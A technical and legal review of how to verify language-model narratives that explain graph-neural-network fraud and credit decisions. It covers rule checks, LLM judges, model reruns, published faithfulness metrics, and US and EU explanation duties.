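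A system also needs a plan for texts that never pass. Pratama and Tseng recommend using a fixed template, such as "The factors that raised the score most were B and C", with the names filled in from the evidence. Because the gains from revision level off quickly, it would be sensible to switch to the template after two revisions. A bank can then make its checks strict, since a false alarm only makes the style somewhat worse.

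### Language models as judges

Many systems skip extraction and have a second language model judge the narrative against the evidence. *FRACTION* graded its case reports this way. A model judge can flag problems that no fixed rule covers, such as an invented motive, but some judges are barely effective.

Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, tested models as judges of explanations of other models, which worked on tables, images and text. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B wrote 940 explanations, and the researchers checked them by hand and found 209 faulty. Two other models then had to accept or reject each explanation.

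| Judge | Faulty texts rejected | Sound texts rejected | Faulty share of accepted texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 of 209 | 0 of 731 | 22% |
| Qwen3 30B | 182 of 209 | 18 of 731 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9 of 209 | 23 of 731 | 22% |

Qwen3 30B was a useful filter, although it accepted 27 faulty texts. DeepSeek-R1 14B made no difference. It agreed with the researchers on 76% of the texts, but accepting every text would have given 78% agreement. Skill at writing explanations was a poor predictor of skill at judging them, since 41% of Qwen3 30B's own explanations were faulty, the highest rate of the three models.

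Mermigkis and colleagues also sent 65 faulty texts back for up to ten revisions, and the judges accepted 63 of them on average. This shows that the writers could usually revise a text until the judges accepted it, but the accepted texts may still contain errors.

Overall agreement with people can hide the same weakness in stronger models. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) used two judges on 130 statements about another language model's goals, 122 of which human annotators had accepted. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators in 93.8% of cases but caught only one of the eight statements they had rejected. Accepting all 130 would have given the same agreement rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed in 96.2% of cases and caught six of the eight. Eight cases are too few to rank the judges, but they show that overall agreement is a poor measure of how well a judge catches errors when most texts are correct. This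 problem gets worse as the writer improves, because fewer of its texts are wrong.

*SimXAI* (2026) reports around 90% agreement on whether a chatbot's replies matched the output of an explanation tool. This is promising, but a bank needs to know what share of wrong replies the judge catches.

A judge's errors also add up over a text. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from document summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B on up to 29%. If Qwen's errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one sentence in about half of five-sentence texts.

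Judges' verdicts also depend on their instructions, as *XAI-Arena* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. In the experiments by Mermigkis and colleagues, removing a list of 15 instructions lowered Qwen3 30B's accuracy on texts with planted errors from 100% to 93%, and DeepSeek-R1 14B's from 40% to 23%.

People aren't a perfect standard either. In the study by Feustel and colleagues, agreement on factual correctness was close to chance among both laypeople and experts, so when a judge disagrees with one reviewer, the reviewer may be wrong.

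Testing the judge on planted errors avoids this problem because the right answer is known. A bank could take correct narratives, reverse one direction or remove the main factor in each, and count how many the judge rejects. It could also give the judge a narrower task. Kim and colleagues asked Claude to extract the text's claim about one trend and left the comparison to a program.

### What a graph needs in addition

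A narrative about a graph can name the right accounts but get the links between them wrong. *From Nodes to Narratives* filters out any node outside the GNN's computation tree, the set of nodes close enough to affect the prediction. This is stricter than checking that the node exists in the graph. The fraud model does only one round of averaging, so an account that pays B but has no link to A can't have influenced A's score, even though it exists.

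A filter that checks only nodes would pass the false sentence "B sends money to C", because both accounts are in the computation tree. To catch the error, the system has to extract the link as a sender, a type and a recipient, then look it up.

**Does the link exist?** B and C have no link to each other, so the sentence about them fails.

One check is whether the text gives the right type for each connection in the graph. A bank's graph may connect two customers because one paid the other or because they share a phone number. If the text describes a shared number as a payment, it could make a married couple appear to be moving money between their accounts.

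**Is the direction of payment right?** This check compares who paid whom in the text with the evidence, because "A received money from B" and "A paid B" describe different roles in a fraud.

A link can pass all three tests and still be a poor explanation. The fraud model averages over A's neighbours without using the direction of payments. The bank's records may show that B paid A, but the direction of that payment can't be a reason for the flag. The system therefore has to check the link against the explainer's evidence as well as the records.

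Claims about several links are harder to check. Checking "the money returns to A" requires searching for a closed path, and checking "most of A's contacts are suspicious" requires counting them. Language models read large graphs poorly, so a program should calculate such facts before the language model writes, as one did with the overtakings in the stock-return study. Using exact account identifiers in the first draft also helps, since a program can't look up "a nearby account". The system can replace the identifiers with more readable wording after the check.

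### Two narratives about account A

We can now apply the checks to two narratives. The first is the false one from the beginning, "A was flagged because it is a new account linked to D". The second is "The model flagged A mainly because of B, then C, and D added to it." The evidence for checking both is the list of contributions, which are 1.8 for B, 1.6 for C, 1.0 for A's own ratio and 0.2 for D.

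| Check | "a new account linked to D" | "mainly B, then C, and D added to it" |
|---|---|---|
| membership | fails: age isn't on the list | passes |
| direction | passes for D, at +0.2 | passes: all three are positive |
| coverage | fails: B is missing | passes |
| value | passes if the account is new | no values to check |
| rank | only one listed factor | passes: 1.8, 1.6, 0.2 |
| links | passes: A and D have a link | passes: all three links exist |

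The false narrative fails two checks, either of which would block it. If the account really is new, a system that only checked facts against the bank's records would have accepted the narrative.

The second narrative passes every check, but it is incomplete because it omits A's own ratio, which contributed five times as much as D. The rank check passes because it compares only the factors in the text. A stricter version that compared positions in the full list would fail the narrative, because D is fourth in that list but third in the text.

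Whether the sentence about D passes also depends on the choice of explainer. The contributions compare D with an account that passes nothing on, and in that comparison D added 0.2. An explainer that deletes links would show that removing D raises the fraud probability from 0.83 to 0.96. "D added to it" would then fail the direction check, even though the account, the fraud model and the text are the same. Passing these checks therefore shows only that a narrative agrees with the explainer.

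## How can the text be checked against the graph model itself?

Rerunning the graph model can show whether a narrative is right about the model, not just whether it agrees with the explainer. A program turns each sentence into a prediction about what the model would do with a different input, then makes that change and reruns the model. If the text says that B raised the score, removing B should lower it. Because this test doesn't use the explainer, it can also expose the explainer's mistakes.

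### Turning a sentence into a rerun

The fraud model averages over A's neighbours, so removing one means averaging over the rest. Without B, the mean of C's 0.8 and D's 0.1 is 0.45, and

s = −3 + 2 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.45 = 0.7

which gives a fraud probability of 0.67, down from 0.83. The other sentences in this table work the same way. The bank flags anything above 0.5.

| Sentence | Change to the input | New probability | Result |
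|---|---|---|---|
| "B raised the risk." | remove B | 0.67 | holds |
| "C raised the risk." | remove C | 0.73 | holds |
| "Without B, the bank would not have flagged A." | remove B | 0.67 | fails: still above 0.5 |
| "Without B and C, the bank would not have flagged A." | remove both | 0.20 | holds |
| "D added to it." | remove D | 0.96 | fails: the risk goes up |
| "A's own habit of forwarding money raised the risk." | set A's ratio to 0 | 0.65 | holds |
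| "The model flagged A because it is new." | make the account older | 0.83 | fails: nothing changes |

If the explainer had mistakenly given the account's age a high score, the sentence about the new account would pass a membership check but still fail the rerun.

Testing one neighbour at a time isn't enough, because no single removal clears account A, and a program that stopped there might report that no link was decisive. The only pair whose removal clears A is B and C. Removing B and D gives 0.94, and removing C and D gives 0.97. Removing all three leaves the model with nothing to average. An account with 100 neighbours has 4,950 pairs, which is a lot to search, but a narrative usually mentions only a few neighbours, and three neighbours can be removed in only seven combinations.

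To find omissions, the program instead changes everything the text names and checks whether the account is still flagged. For "A was flagged because it is a new account linked to D", it would make A older and delete D. The probability then rises to 0.96, so the text leaves out whatever keeps A flagged.

### Both statements about D are true

The statement "D added to it" fails the rerun but agrees with D's additive contribution of +0.2. Both results are correct because the two checks compare D with different things.

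If the program keeps the link and sets D's ratio to zero, the comparison behind the +0.2, the probability drops from 0.83 to 0.80, so D's actual behaviour makes A look slightly worse than a ratio of zero would. Deleting the link leaves A with only B and C as neighbours. Because the model takes an average, this has the same effect as replacing D with an account whose ratio is 0.85, the mean of B and C, and D's actual ratio of 0.1 makes A look much better than that.

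For any reference ratio r, D's effect on s is

2 × (0.1 − r)

which is +0.2 for r = 0 and −1.5 for r = 0.85. A bank might prefer to compare D with its average customer. If that customer forwards 30% of incoming money within a day, D's effect is −0.4.

A narrative therefore has to include the comparison it is based on. It is correct to say that D lowered the score compared with having only B and C as neighbours, and also that D raised it slightly compared with a neighbour that forwards nothing. "D added to the score" can't be judged without a comparison. For a customer considering whether to stop dealing with D, the result of deleting the link is more useful, because she can end the relationship but can't change how D handles its money.

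When a model takes a plain average over neighbours, the effects of deleting each neighbour in turn always sum to zero. Here, removing B lowers s by 0.9, removing C lowers it by 0.6, and removing D raises it by 1.5. Unless all the neighbours have the same ratio, some will therefore seem to count in the customer's favour, however suspicious they are. If A's three neighbours had ratios of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, deleting the last one would raise the fraud probability, and a narrative based on deletion would say that an account forwarding 80% of its money made A look safer. That is true of the calculation, but few readers would understand it correctly without being told that the other two neighbours had higher ratios.

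### Verifying a narrated counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to check against the graph model, because the program that finds the change has already run the GNN to confirm that the class flips. The finding is therefore correct when the language model receives it, and the risk is that the model retells it badly.

A program checks the text by extracting the change it describes, applying that change to the original graph, rerunning the GNN and comparing the new class with the one in the text. If the text also describes the change as the smallest possible, or every part of it as necessary, the program can restore each deleted link separately and rerun the GNN.

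A language model might write, "Without its links to B and C, the bank would not have flagged A." Restoring B gives 0.73 and restoring C gives 0.67, and A is still flagged in both cases, so both deletions were needed. Simplifying the sentence by leaving out C would make the counterfactual false, because rerunning the graph model with only the link to B deleted gives 0.67.

Giorgi and colleagues instead use a program to compare the six facts on the language model's form with the stored graphs. This is stricter than a rerun in one respect: a single wrong neighbour counts as a failure even if the text names the right deletion. But the program checks the form, not the prose, and doesn't rerun the GNN. Explanations needed only five correct facts out of six to go on to human raters, so a text with the wrong neighbours could still qualify. On the Cora dataset of computer science papers, the raters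 gave explanations of deleted links 3.00 out of 5 for overall clarity, compared with 3.80 for explanations of changed words.

Rerunning the GNN can confirm that a change flips the class, but not that the text gives the right reason for the flip. For example, an explanation may attribute a paper's new category to its neighbours' new categories. The GNN doesn't take those categories as input, so no edit to the input can test the claim, and a system should delete it. If the explanation instead claims that the words in a neighbouring paper mattered, the system could test this by keeping the link to that paper and blanking out its words.

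### What GraphNarrator's scores measure

Pan and colleagues report two measures of faithfulness for GraphNarrator. Simulatability is how often someone can infer the GNN's class from the explanation. PMI-10% applies f_S, the training formula that rewards help in guessing the important words, to the 10% of words that the explainer scored highest. These are the results on Cora:

| Explanations from | Simulatability | PMI-10% |
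|---|---|---|
| GraphNarrator | 0.97 | 0.418 |
| GraphNarrator "w/o saliency" | 0.97 | 0.402 |
| GPT-4o, without special training | 0.95 | 0.414 |

If PMI uses the natural logarithm, GraphNarrator's explanations make the important words 1.52 times as probable, compared with 1.49 times without saliency. This small difference might mean that the explainer's findings have almost no effect on these scores.

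That depends on what the middle row leaves out, which Pan and colleagues don't define. Their appendix contains two versions of the prompt, one with each word's score in brackets after it and one without. The row most likely means that GPT-4o-mini drafted the training explanations using the version without scores, although that version oddly still includes an instruction to "make good use" of them. If so, the explainer could still have influenced the result, because f_S helped to select the drafts for training. So the comparison suggests that the scores in the prompt made little difference, but it doesn't show what would happen with no explainer at all.

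GPT-4o's result is easier to interpret because the model received the papers' text and the GNN's prediction, but no word scores and no training on selected examples. Its explanations still scored within 0.02 of GraphNarrator's on simulatability and within 0.004 on PMI-10%.

GraphNarrator's lead is larger on the other two datasets. On DBLP, the larger citation network, its simulatability is 0.95 against GPT-4o's 0.82, and its PMI-10% is 0.155 against 0.142. On history books, its simulatability is 0.96 against 0.89, and its PMI-10% is 0.533 against 0.456. Pan and colleagues attribute the small gain on Cora to poor text quality. Training clearly improves the scores on the other datasets, but we can't tell from these results whether it does so by teaching the student about the GNN or by teaching it a style that suits the measures.

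On text, an explanation can score well on PMI just by summarising the paper well. A GNN that recognises papers on reinforcement learning, for example, will probably react to words such as "reward" and "agent", which any good summary of such a paper helps a reader guess. GraphNarrator's PMI falls as the test includes less important words, from 0.418 for the top 10% to 0.290 for the top 20% and 0.227 for the top 30%. GPT-4o's scores fall in almost the same way, from 0.414 to 0.284 and 0.225, although it never received the explainer's ranking. The fall is therefore weak evidence that GraphNarrator's explanations follow that ranking. A better test would replace the important words with ones that matter to a different GNN trained on the same papers. An explanation that is specific to the first GNN should then score lower.

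### When the explanation gives away the answer

One of GraphNarrator's published explanations opens by naming the paper's category, "Reinforcement Learning", so a reader can infer the GNN's class from the opening alone. Pan and colleagues hid the label when they scored drafts for training, but they don't say whether they also hid it in the final test. If they left it visible, a simulatability of 0.97 mostly shows that the explanations name the class.

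Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for this problem. They argue that an observer can be right for two uninformative reasons: the input alone makes the answer obvious, or the explanation restates the answer. Their score, LAS, deals with each in turn. It counts only the improvement over guessing from the input, and it calculates that improvement separately for explanations that leak the answer and explanations that don't. An explanation leaks if the observer can get the answer from it without the input. The final score is the plain average of the two groups:

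LAS = ½ × (gain among leaking explanations + gain among the others)

Suppose an observer tries to guess a fraud model's decisions on 100 accounts, first from the bank's records alone and then from the records and a narrative.

| Narratives | Right from the records | Right with the narrative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 that leak the decision | 74 | 90 | 0.18 |
| 10 that don't | 6 | 7 | 0.10 |

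Ordinary simulatability is 0.97, the same as GraphNarrator's score on Cora. LAS is 0.14.

The correction becomes unreliable when nearly all explanations leak. If the observer had got five of the last ten accounts right instead of seven, LAS would have fallen from 0.14 to 0.04. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) points out that frequent leakage can overwhelm the averaging. High rates are normal. Hase and colleagues estimate that explanations written by people leak the answer about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions and about 97% on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. In the second set, half of the LAS score depends on about 3% of the explanations. They don't consider leaking a fault in itself, since it is hard to explain a decision without hinting at it.

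LAS still doesn't distinguish true reasons from false ones. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, models that were given an answer and wrote an explanation for it scored higher than models that wrote one from the input alone, so after-the-fact justification scores well. The false narrative about account A, "a new account linked to D", would also score well.

Asking the observer to predict what the model would do if A had no link to D, instead of asking her to guess the decision, would reveal the error. If she believed the false narrative, she would expect the probability to fall, but the rerun gives 0.96. The faithful narrative, in which B and C mattered most, would lead her to expect correctly that the probability would fall if B were removed.

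### A plain language model beats GSPELL on Cora

*From Nodes to Narratives* does rerun the GNN, on the target and the neighbours that GSPELL's text lists as supporting the classification. Fidelity here is the share of cases in which the GNN gives the same class for the subgraph alone as for the full graph. These are the results on Cora:

| Explanatory subgraph | Fidelity | Average number of nodes |
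|---|---|---|
| the target paper alone | 77.5% | 1.0 |
| GSPELL | 86.5% | 2.1 |
| plain language model | 94.5% | 3.3 |
| random half of the neighbourhood | 93.7% | 18.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 96.5% | 17.9 |

The random half does so well because papers tend to cite papers in their own field. A large random sample has about the same mix of fields as the whole neighbourhood, so the GNN usually gives the same answer. *From Nodes to Narratives* makes this point itself.

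The plain language model is more of a problem for the paper's argument. It is the same Llama 3.1 8B that GSPELL uses, but its prompt contained the papers' words instead of the GNN's embeddings. The rest of the prompt was apparently the same, including the GNN's predicted category. The plain model therefore had only the input and the prediction, a set-up that the paper calls "theoretically wrong", yet it got a higher fidelity score than GSPELL. It also scored higher on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles (91.4% against 86.5%), but lower on Amazon products (86.0% against 91.1%).

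This is partly because the plain model's explanations were larger on all three datasets. On Cora, GSPELL's subgraphs contain about 1.1 neighbours besides the target and gain 9 points over the target alone, while the plain model's contain about 2.3 and gain 17. Both gain roughly eight points per neighbour, so the embeddings may have shortened the explanations without making the choice of neighbours much better or worse.

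The more basic problem is that a language model can get high fidelity with no information about the GNN except the category it predicted. The language model can pick the neighbours that fit that category and leave out the rest, and a GNN that averages over what remains will tend to predict the same category. In the fraud example, someone who knew only that the bank had flagged A and that forwarding money quickly is suspicious would select B and C, and those two alone are enough to keep the flag.

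Results for three types of GNN fit this account. On the Amazon data, the plain model's explanations averaged 4.90, 4.92 and 4.90 nodes, so their size hardly depended on the GNN. Their fidelity was 86.0%, 96.5% and 86.0%, compared with 91.1%, 86.8% and 73.7% for GSPELL. For the last two GNNs, GSPELL's fidelity was lower than that of the random half of the neighbourhood, though GSPELL used fewer nodes.

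On LIAR, a fake-news dataset that links political statements to their speakers and topics, the target alone scores 100% on fidelity, as does every other method. Deleting all the neighbours never changed the class the GNN predicted, so the right explanation would say that the links didn't decide the prediction. The fidelity score doesn't fall when a text names the speaker as a reason, because adding the speaker to the subgraph also gives 100%. The GNN was right on only 29% of the test cases, so LIAR is a poor choice for testing explanations of what a graph model learned from links.

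### Removing the neighbours the text names

A better test of GSPELL's text uses its lists of which neighbours support the classification and which do not. *From Nodes to Narratives* deletes the neighbours listed as supporting, reruns the GNN and records how far its accuracy falls. It then does the same for an equal number of random nodes, and for the neighbours listed as not supporting. The table gives the falls in percentage points.

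| Deleted nodes | Amazon | Cora | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| supporting, according to the text | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
| same number at random | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| not supporting, according to the text | 3.0 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

The first two rows are good evidence for GSPELL. On all three datasets, the nodes it names matter more to the GNN's predictions than random nodes do.

The last row is less encouraging. If the text is right that these neighbours didn't support the classification, deleting them should do little harm or even help. The paper describes the falls as low and takes them as confirmation that GSPELL detects irrelevant nodes. That is plausible for Amazon, but on Cora and WikiCS, deleting these neighbours did more damage than deleting the ones listed as supportive. The text may list more neighbours as unsupportive than as supportive, in which case deleting them removes more of the graph.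 A comparison with random deletions of the same size would settle this, but the paper makes that comparison only for the supporting nodes.

The test also measures accuracy against the true label, whereas a test of faithfulness should count changes in the GNN's own prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. Suppose the GNN misclassifies a paper because of one misleading neighbour, and the text correctly names that neighbour. Deleting it might correct the GNN's answer, in which case accuracy would rise and the faithful explanation would score lower.

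This comparison omits the plain language model but should include it, because the main question about GSPELL is whether the GNN's embeddings help Llama identify the neighbours that the GNN relied on. If deleting the neighbours chosen by the plain model affected the GNN's predictions as much as deleting those chosen by GSPELL, the embeddings would have added little faithfulness.

### Explaining a model that has learned nothing

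Another approach is to replace the model with a random one while keeping the case the same. The narrative should change if it describes the model, but stay much the same if it describes only the case.

Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DISSOLVR* with a system that predicts how well a molecule dissolves. The predictor is a set of boosted trees that uses molecular measurements, so it isn't a GNN, though the test would work for one. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the explanations in six stages, using Shapley values, the paths taken through the trees, and weights for interactions between the molecule and the solvent. For each of 30 samples, it wrote one explanation for the trained predictor and one for a randomly initialised copy, with identical instructions. A language model then rated how closely the two explanations agreed, from 1 to 5.

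| Aspect | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| conclusion | 1.37 |
| reasoning | 1.53 |
| causes named | 1.90 |
| points covered | 2.53 |
| mean of the four | 1.83 |

Low agreement is the desired result here because it shows that Gemini wasn't writing the same general chemistry about a molecule whatever evidence it received. This matters because a reader couldn't easily tell a case report like *FRACTION*'s from an explanation of a model.

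Ramani and colleagues go further and call the narratives "strictly faithful" to the evidence. The test doesn't support that, because two narratives can differ and both be wrong. A language model that reversed the direction of every Shapley value would still pass, because it would write very different texts for the trained and random predictors.

The predicted solubility is also a confounder. Gemini receives it from the third stage on, and the random copy presumably predicts different values. A language model that saw only the molecule and the prediction would also write different texts for "highly soluble" and "poorly soluble". Agreement was lowest on the conclusion, as one would expect if the prediction accounted for much of the difference.

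The published table also doesn't show how closely two narratives for the *same* trained predictor match. They wouldn't match perfectly, because Gemini's output involves some randomness. A score of 1.83 would be striking if such pairs averaged 4.5, but weak if they averaged 2.5.

The instructions may also have lowered the scores. In the fifth stage, Gemini checks its own explanation and is instructed to prefer text that would differ substantially for an untrained model. This is reasonable, but it means the system was instructed to do well on this test. Gemini must also flag any claim that violates the laws of chemistry, even if the Shapley values imply it. A random predictor's evidence would often imply such claims, so this rule could change the random predictor's narratives more than the trained predictor's. The rule also works against faithfulness, because if the trained predictor had learned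 something chemically absurd, Gemini would have to remove an accurate description of it.

A stricter version of the test compares the old fraud model with its replacement, which ignores the neighbours. Both give account A a probability of 0.83, so a difference between their narratives can't come from the prediction. A researcher could generate several narratives for each model and check that they differ more between the models than within each one. She could then test every narrative's claims on both models. "B raised the risk" should hold for the old model, where removing B lowers the probability to 0.67, and fail for the replacement, where it stays at 0.83. "A's own habit of forwarding money raised the risk" holds for both, since setting A's ratio to zero gives 0.65 under the old model and 0.05 under the replacement. A narrative that made only this second claim would be true of the old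 model but would leave out the neighbours, which contributed most to that model's prediction.

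## What do the law and supervisors require in finance?

As of December 2026, a lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must give its actual reasons. A lender in the European Union must do the same if a computer made the decision. An explanation that cites a factor the model didn't use would breach both duties. A customer whose account the bank froze on suspicion of fraud has much weaker rights, because most duties to explain a decision apply only to credit, and secrecy rules may forbid the bank to tell her why it acted.

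### Refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the lender's reasons. Regulation B requires those reasons to be specific and to be the principal ones, so "your score was too low" isn't enough. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or, if a scoring system made the decision, factors that the system scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, and it must give the true reason even if the applicant won't see how that reason relates to repaying a loan.

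The loan narrative that Pratama and Tseng audited would fail the legal requirements because it left out the main reason for the decision and presented factors that had lowered the predicted risk, including age, as reasons against the applicant. The Act restricts how lenders may use age, so a lender that sent this narrative would appear to admit discrimination in writing.

Regulation B requires a lender to report a reason even if it seems odd, but weaker language models tend to replace an odd reason with a more sensible one.

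The commentary also accepts two ways of finding the principal reasons. Both identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below a comparison group, which can be all applicants or only those who narrowly passed. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

Suppose a lender used the old fraud model to refuse a loan to the owner of account A. If the average applicant forwards 30% of incoming money within a day, and so do the average applicant's contacts, the contributions become:

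| Factor | Compared with zero | Compared with the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| B | +1.8 | +1.2 |
| C | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| A's own ratio | +1.0 | +0.4 |
| D | +0.2 | −0.4 |

D would then count in the applicant's favour, so the lender couldn't give it as a reason for the refusal. A narrative based on the first column could name D and still match the explainer's output perfectly. GNNExplainer's unsigned scores would be an even worse basis for the letter.

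### What happened to the circulars on algorithms

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer lending, took the position in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders could not use an algorithm so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for a decision. A law firm's summary on JD Supra added that buying the model from another company is no excuse. The CFPB (2023) then said that lenders could not pick reasons from its sample form if none of them accurately described the decision.

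These circulars are no longer the regulator's current position. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists "multiple guidance items" on AI-based credit refusals among the withdrawals, presumably including the 2023 circular. According to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the decision is "not necessarily final", but for now the bureau shouldn't enforce or rely on the documents.

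The withdrawal removed the bureau's interpretation but left the Act and Regulation B in place. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argues that many of the withdrawn documents are still useful in consumers' lawsuits. A bank that sends false reasons therefore still takes a legal risk, even if the bureau is unlikely to pursue it.

Regulation B doesn't cover every fraud decision. Freezing a payment account isn't a refusal of credit, so account A's owner couldn't use the regulation to demand an explanation of the freeze. She could demand an explanation if the bank turned down her loan application because of the same fraud score.

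### Bank supervisors leave out the language model

On 17 April 2026, three US bank supervisors replaced their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses and bad decisions caused by faulty or misused models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. A GNN fits this definition, and a graph explainer arguably does too, since it estimates how much each input mattered.

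The guidance covers the evidence behind a narrative, but not the narrative or the language model that writes it. A footnote excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", though the guidance still holds banks responsible for choosing suitable controls for excluded tools.

Even for the GNN, the guidance sets few expectations for explanation. It mentions "interpretability measures" as one way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. The supervisors expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. A false reason in a letter refusing credit could count as either, but it would be harder to argue that an unfaithful narrative in an investigator's queue does.

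At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The OCC also announced that the supervisors would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. More specific expectations may follow, but the April guidance contains none for generated explanations.

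International supervisors have been more direct about the weaknesses of explainers. *Managing explanations* (2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, warns that explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. A bank that uses such a technique to validate its GNN would need to validate the technique too before letting a language model write anything from the results.

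### A ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known as CK, after an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The company told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

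That explanation didn't fit the decision, because the information CK received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company hadn't explained enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had. CK went back to court, and the judges in Vienna referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

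In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the GDPR as granting a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. If the claimant had received a different result from the one used against her, the company had to explain how it reached the one used against her.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. The narrative that attributes the decision to account A's age would fail this requirement even if the account were new. A case report like *FRACTION*'s, which only justifies a label, would also fail if a bank presented it as the explanation of an automated decision.

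The judgment also requires the explanation to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The company must provide one however complex its system is. A bank therefore couldn't satisfy the GDPR by sending a customer her 32 embedding values, or avoid the duty by saying that nobody knows what they mean. A language model can help make the explanation readable if it receives the right evidence.

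A list of the top two factors may be too short, because the judges also required that the person be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. For account A, that would include the record of whom she exchanges money with. The model receives the account's age but gives it no weight, so it would be accurate to say that the bank supplied the age to the model and that it had no effect.

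### A right to the truth, but not to the proof

The Vienna court also asked whether CK could demand enough information to check the explanation. It feared that companies could otherwise give false explanations. Its expert had proposed that the company give her the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her verify these, the company would also have had to give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

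The Court of Justice of the European Union didn't adopt this list. Another part of the same article lets CK check whether the company's data about her are correct, but the judgment doesn't guarantee her the means to rerun the calculation. This matters because readers rarely notice when a plausible narrative misdescribes a model. A data protection authority is better placed to check because the GDPR lets it obtain all the information it needs. For instance, it could have the bank remove a neighbour and rerun the GNN.

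The right also has a limited scope, covering at least decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank might argue that an investigator, not the model, decided to freeze account A, so the right doesn't apply. But the Court read the rule broadly in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary, a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. By analogy, the rule may still apply when an investigator approves whatever the model flags, although *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies.

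If the investigator really decides for herself, her own reasons matter. A case report she relied on might then belong in the explanation, even if the report doesn't describe the model.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act contains another right to an explanation, which applies even when the decision isn't fully automated. Article 86, reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems. A person seriously affected by such a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A factor that played no part in the decision can't be one of its main elements, so an invented reason shouldn't satisfy Article 86 either.

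It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and EdLaw's version of the timetable in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* makes no exception for Article 86. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules apply to credit scoring only from 2 December 2027.

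Under the same regulation, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this clause covers Article 86 as well as the postponed rules. Every credit model in use today went into service before December 2027, so its users probably don't have to give explanations under Article 86 for now, and perhaps won't have to later if they keep the same design. But banks retrain their models often, and it isn't obvious whether training the same GNN on a newer graph changes its design.

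Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, consumers have new rights if a lender's assessment of them *involves* automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, give their own view, and request a review. These rights cover the common case in which a model scores the application and an employee signs off. Because the law is a directive, the details depend on each country's legislation.

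### Fraud detection falls outside the high-risk category

The AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes in *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). But the Act excludes systems that detect financial fraud from this category. So if a model only looks for fraud, like the one that flagged account A, the customer couldn't rely on the credit category to demand an explanation under Article 86.

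The exception for fraud detection is harder to apply when the same system also scores credit. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories. According to the law firm William Fry, a system intended for credit scoring stays high-risk under the draft even if it also supports fraud detection, unless the fraud function counts as a separate system with its own purpose.

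Graph models make this separation difficult, because a bank can feed one set of embeddings to several models. If the same GNN supplies both a loan model and a money-mule detector, the loan model is high-risk, but whether the detector is a separate system may depend on how the bank designed and documented the two.

The GDPR has no matching exception for fraud models. An automatic freeze that seriously affects a customer could still entitle her to an explanation, unless another law restricts that right.

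### When the reason is another customer

A faithful explanation of why account A was flagged has to include how B and C handle their money, which is personal data if B and C are people. Explaining a loan decision by the applicant's income doesn't raise this problem, because the income is her own data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal other people's data or a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court found a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, incompatible with the GDPR. It also repeated that protecting others shouldn't mean giving the person no information at all.

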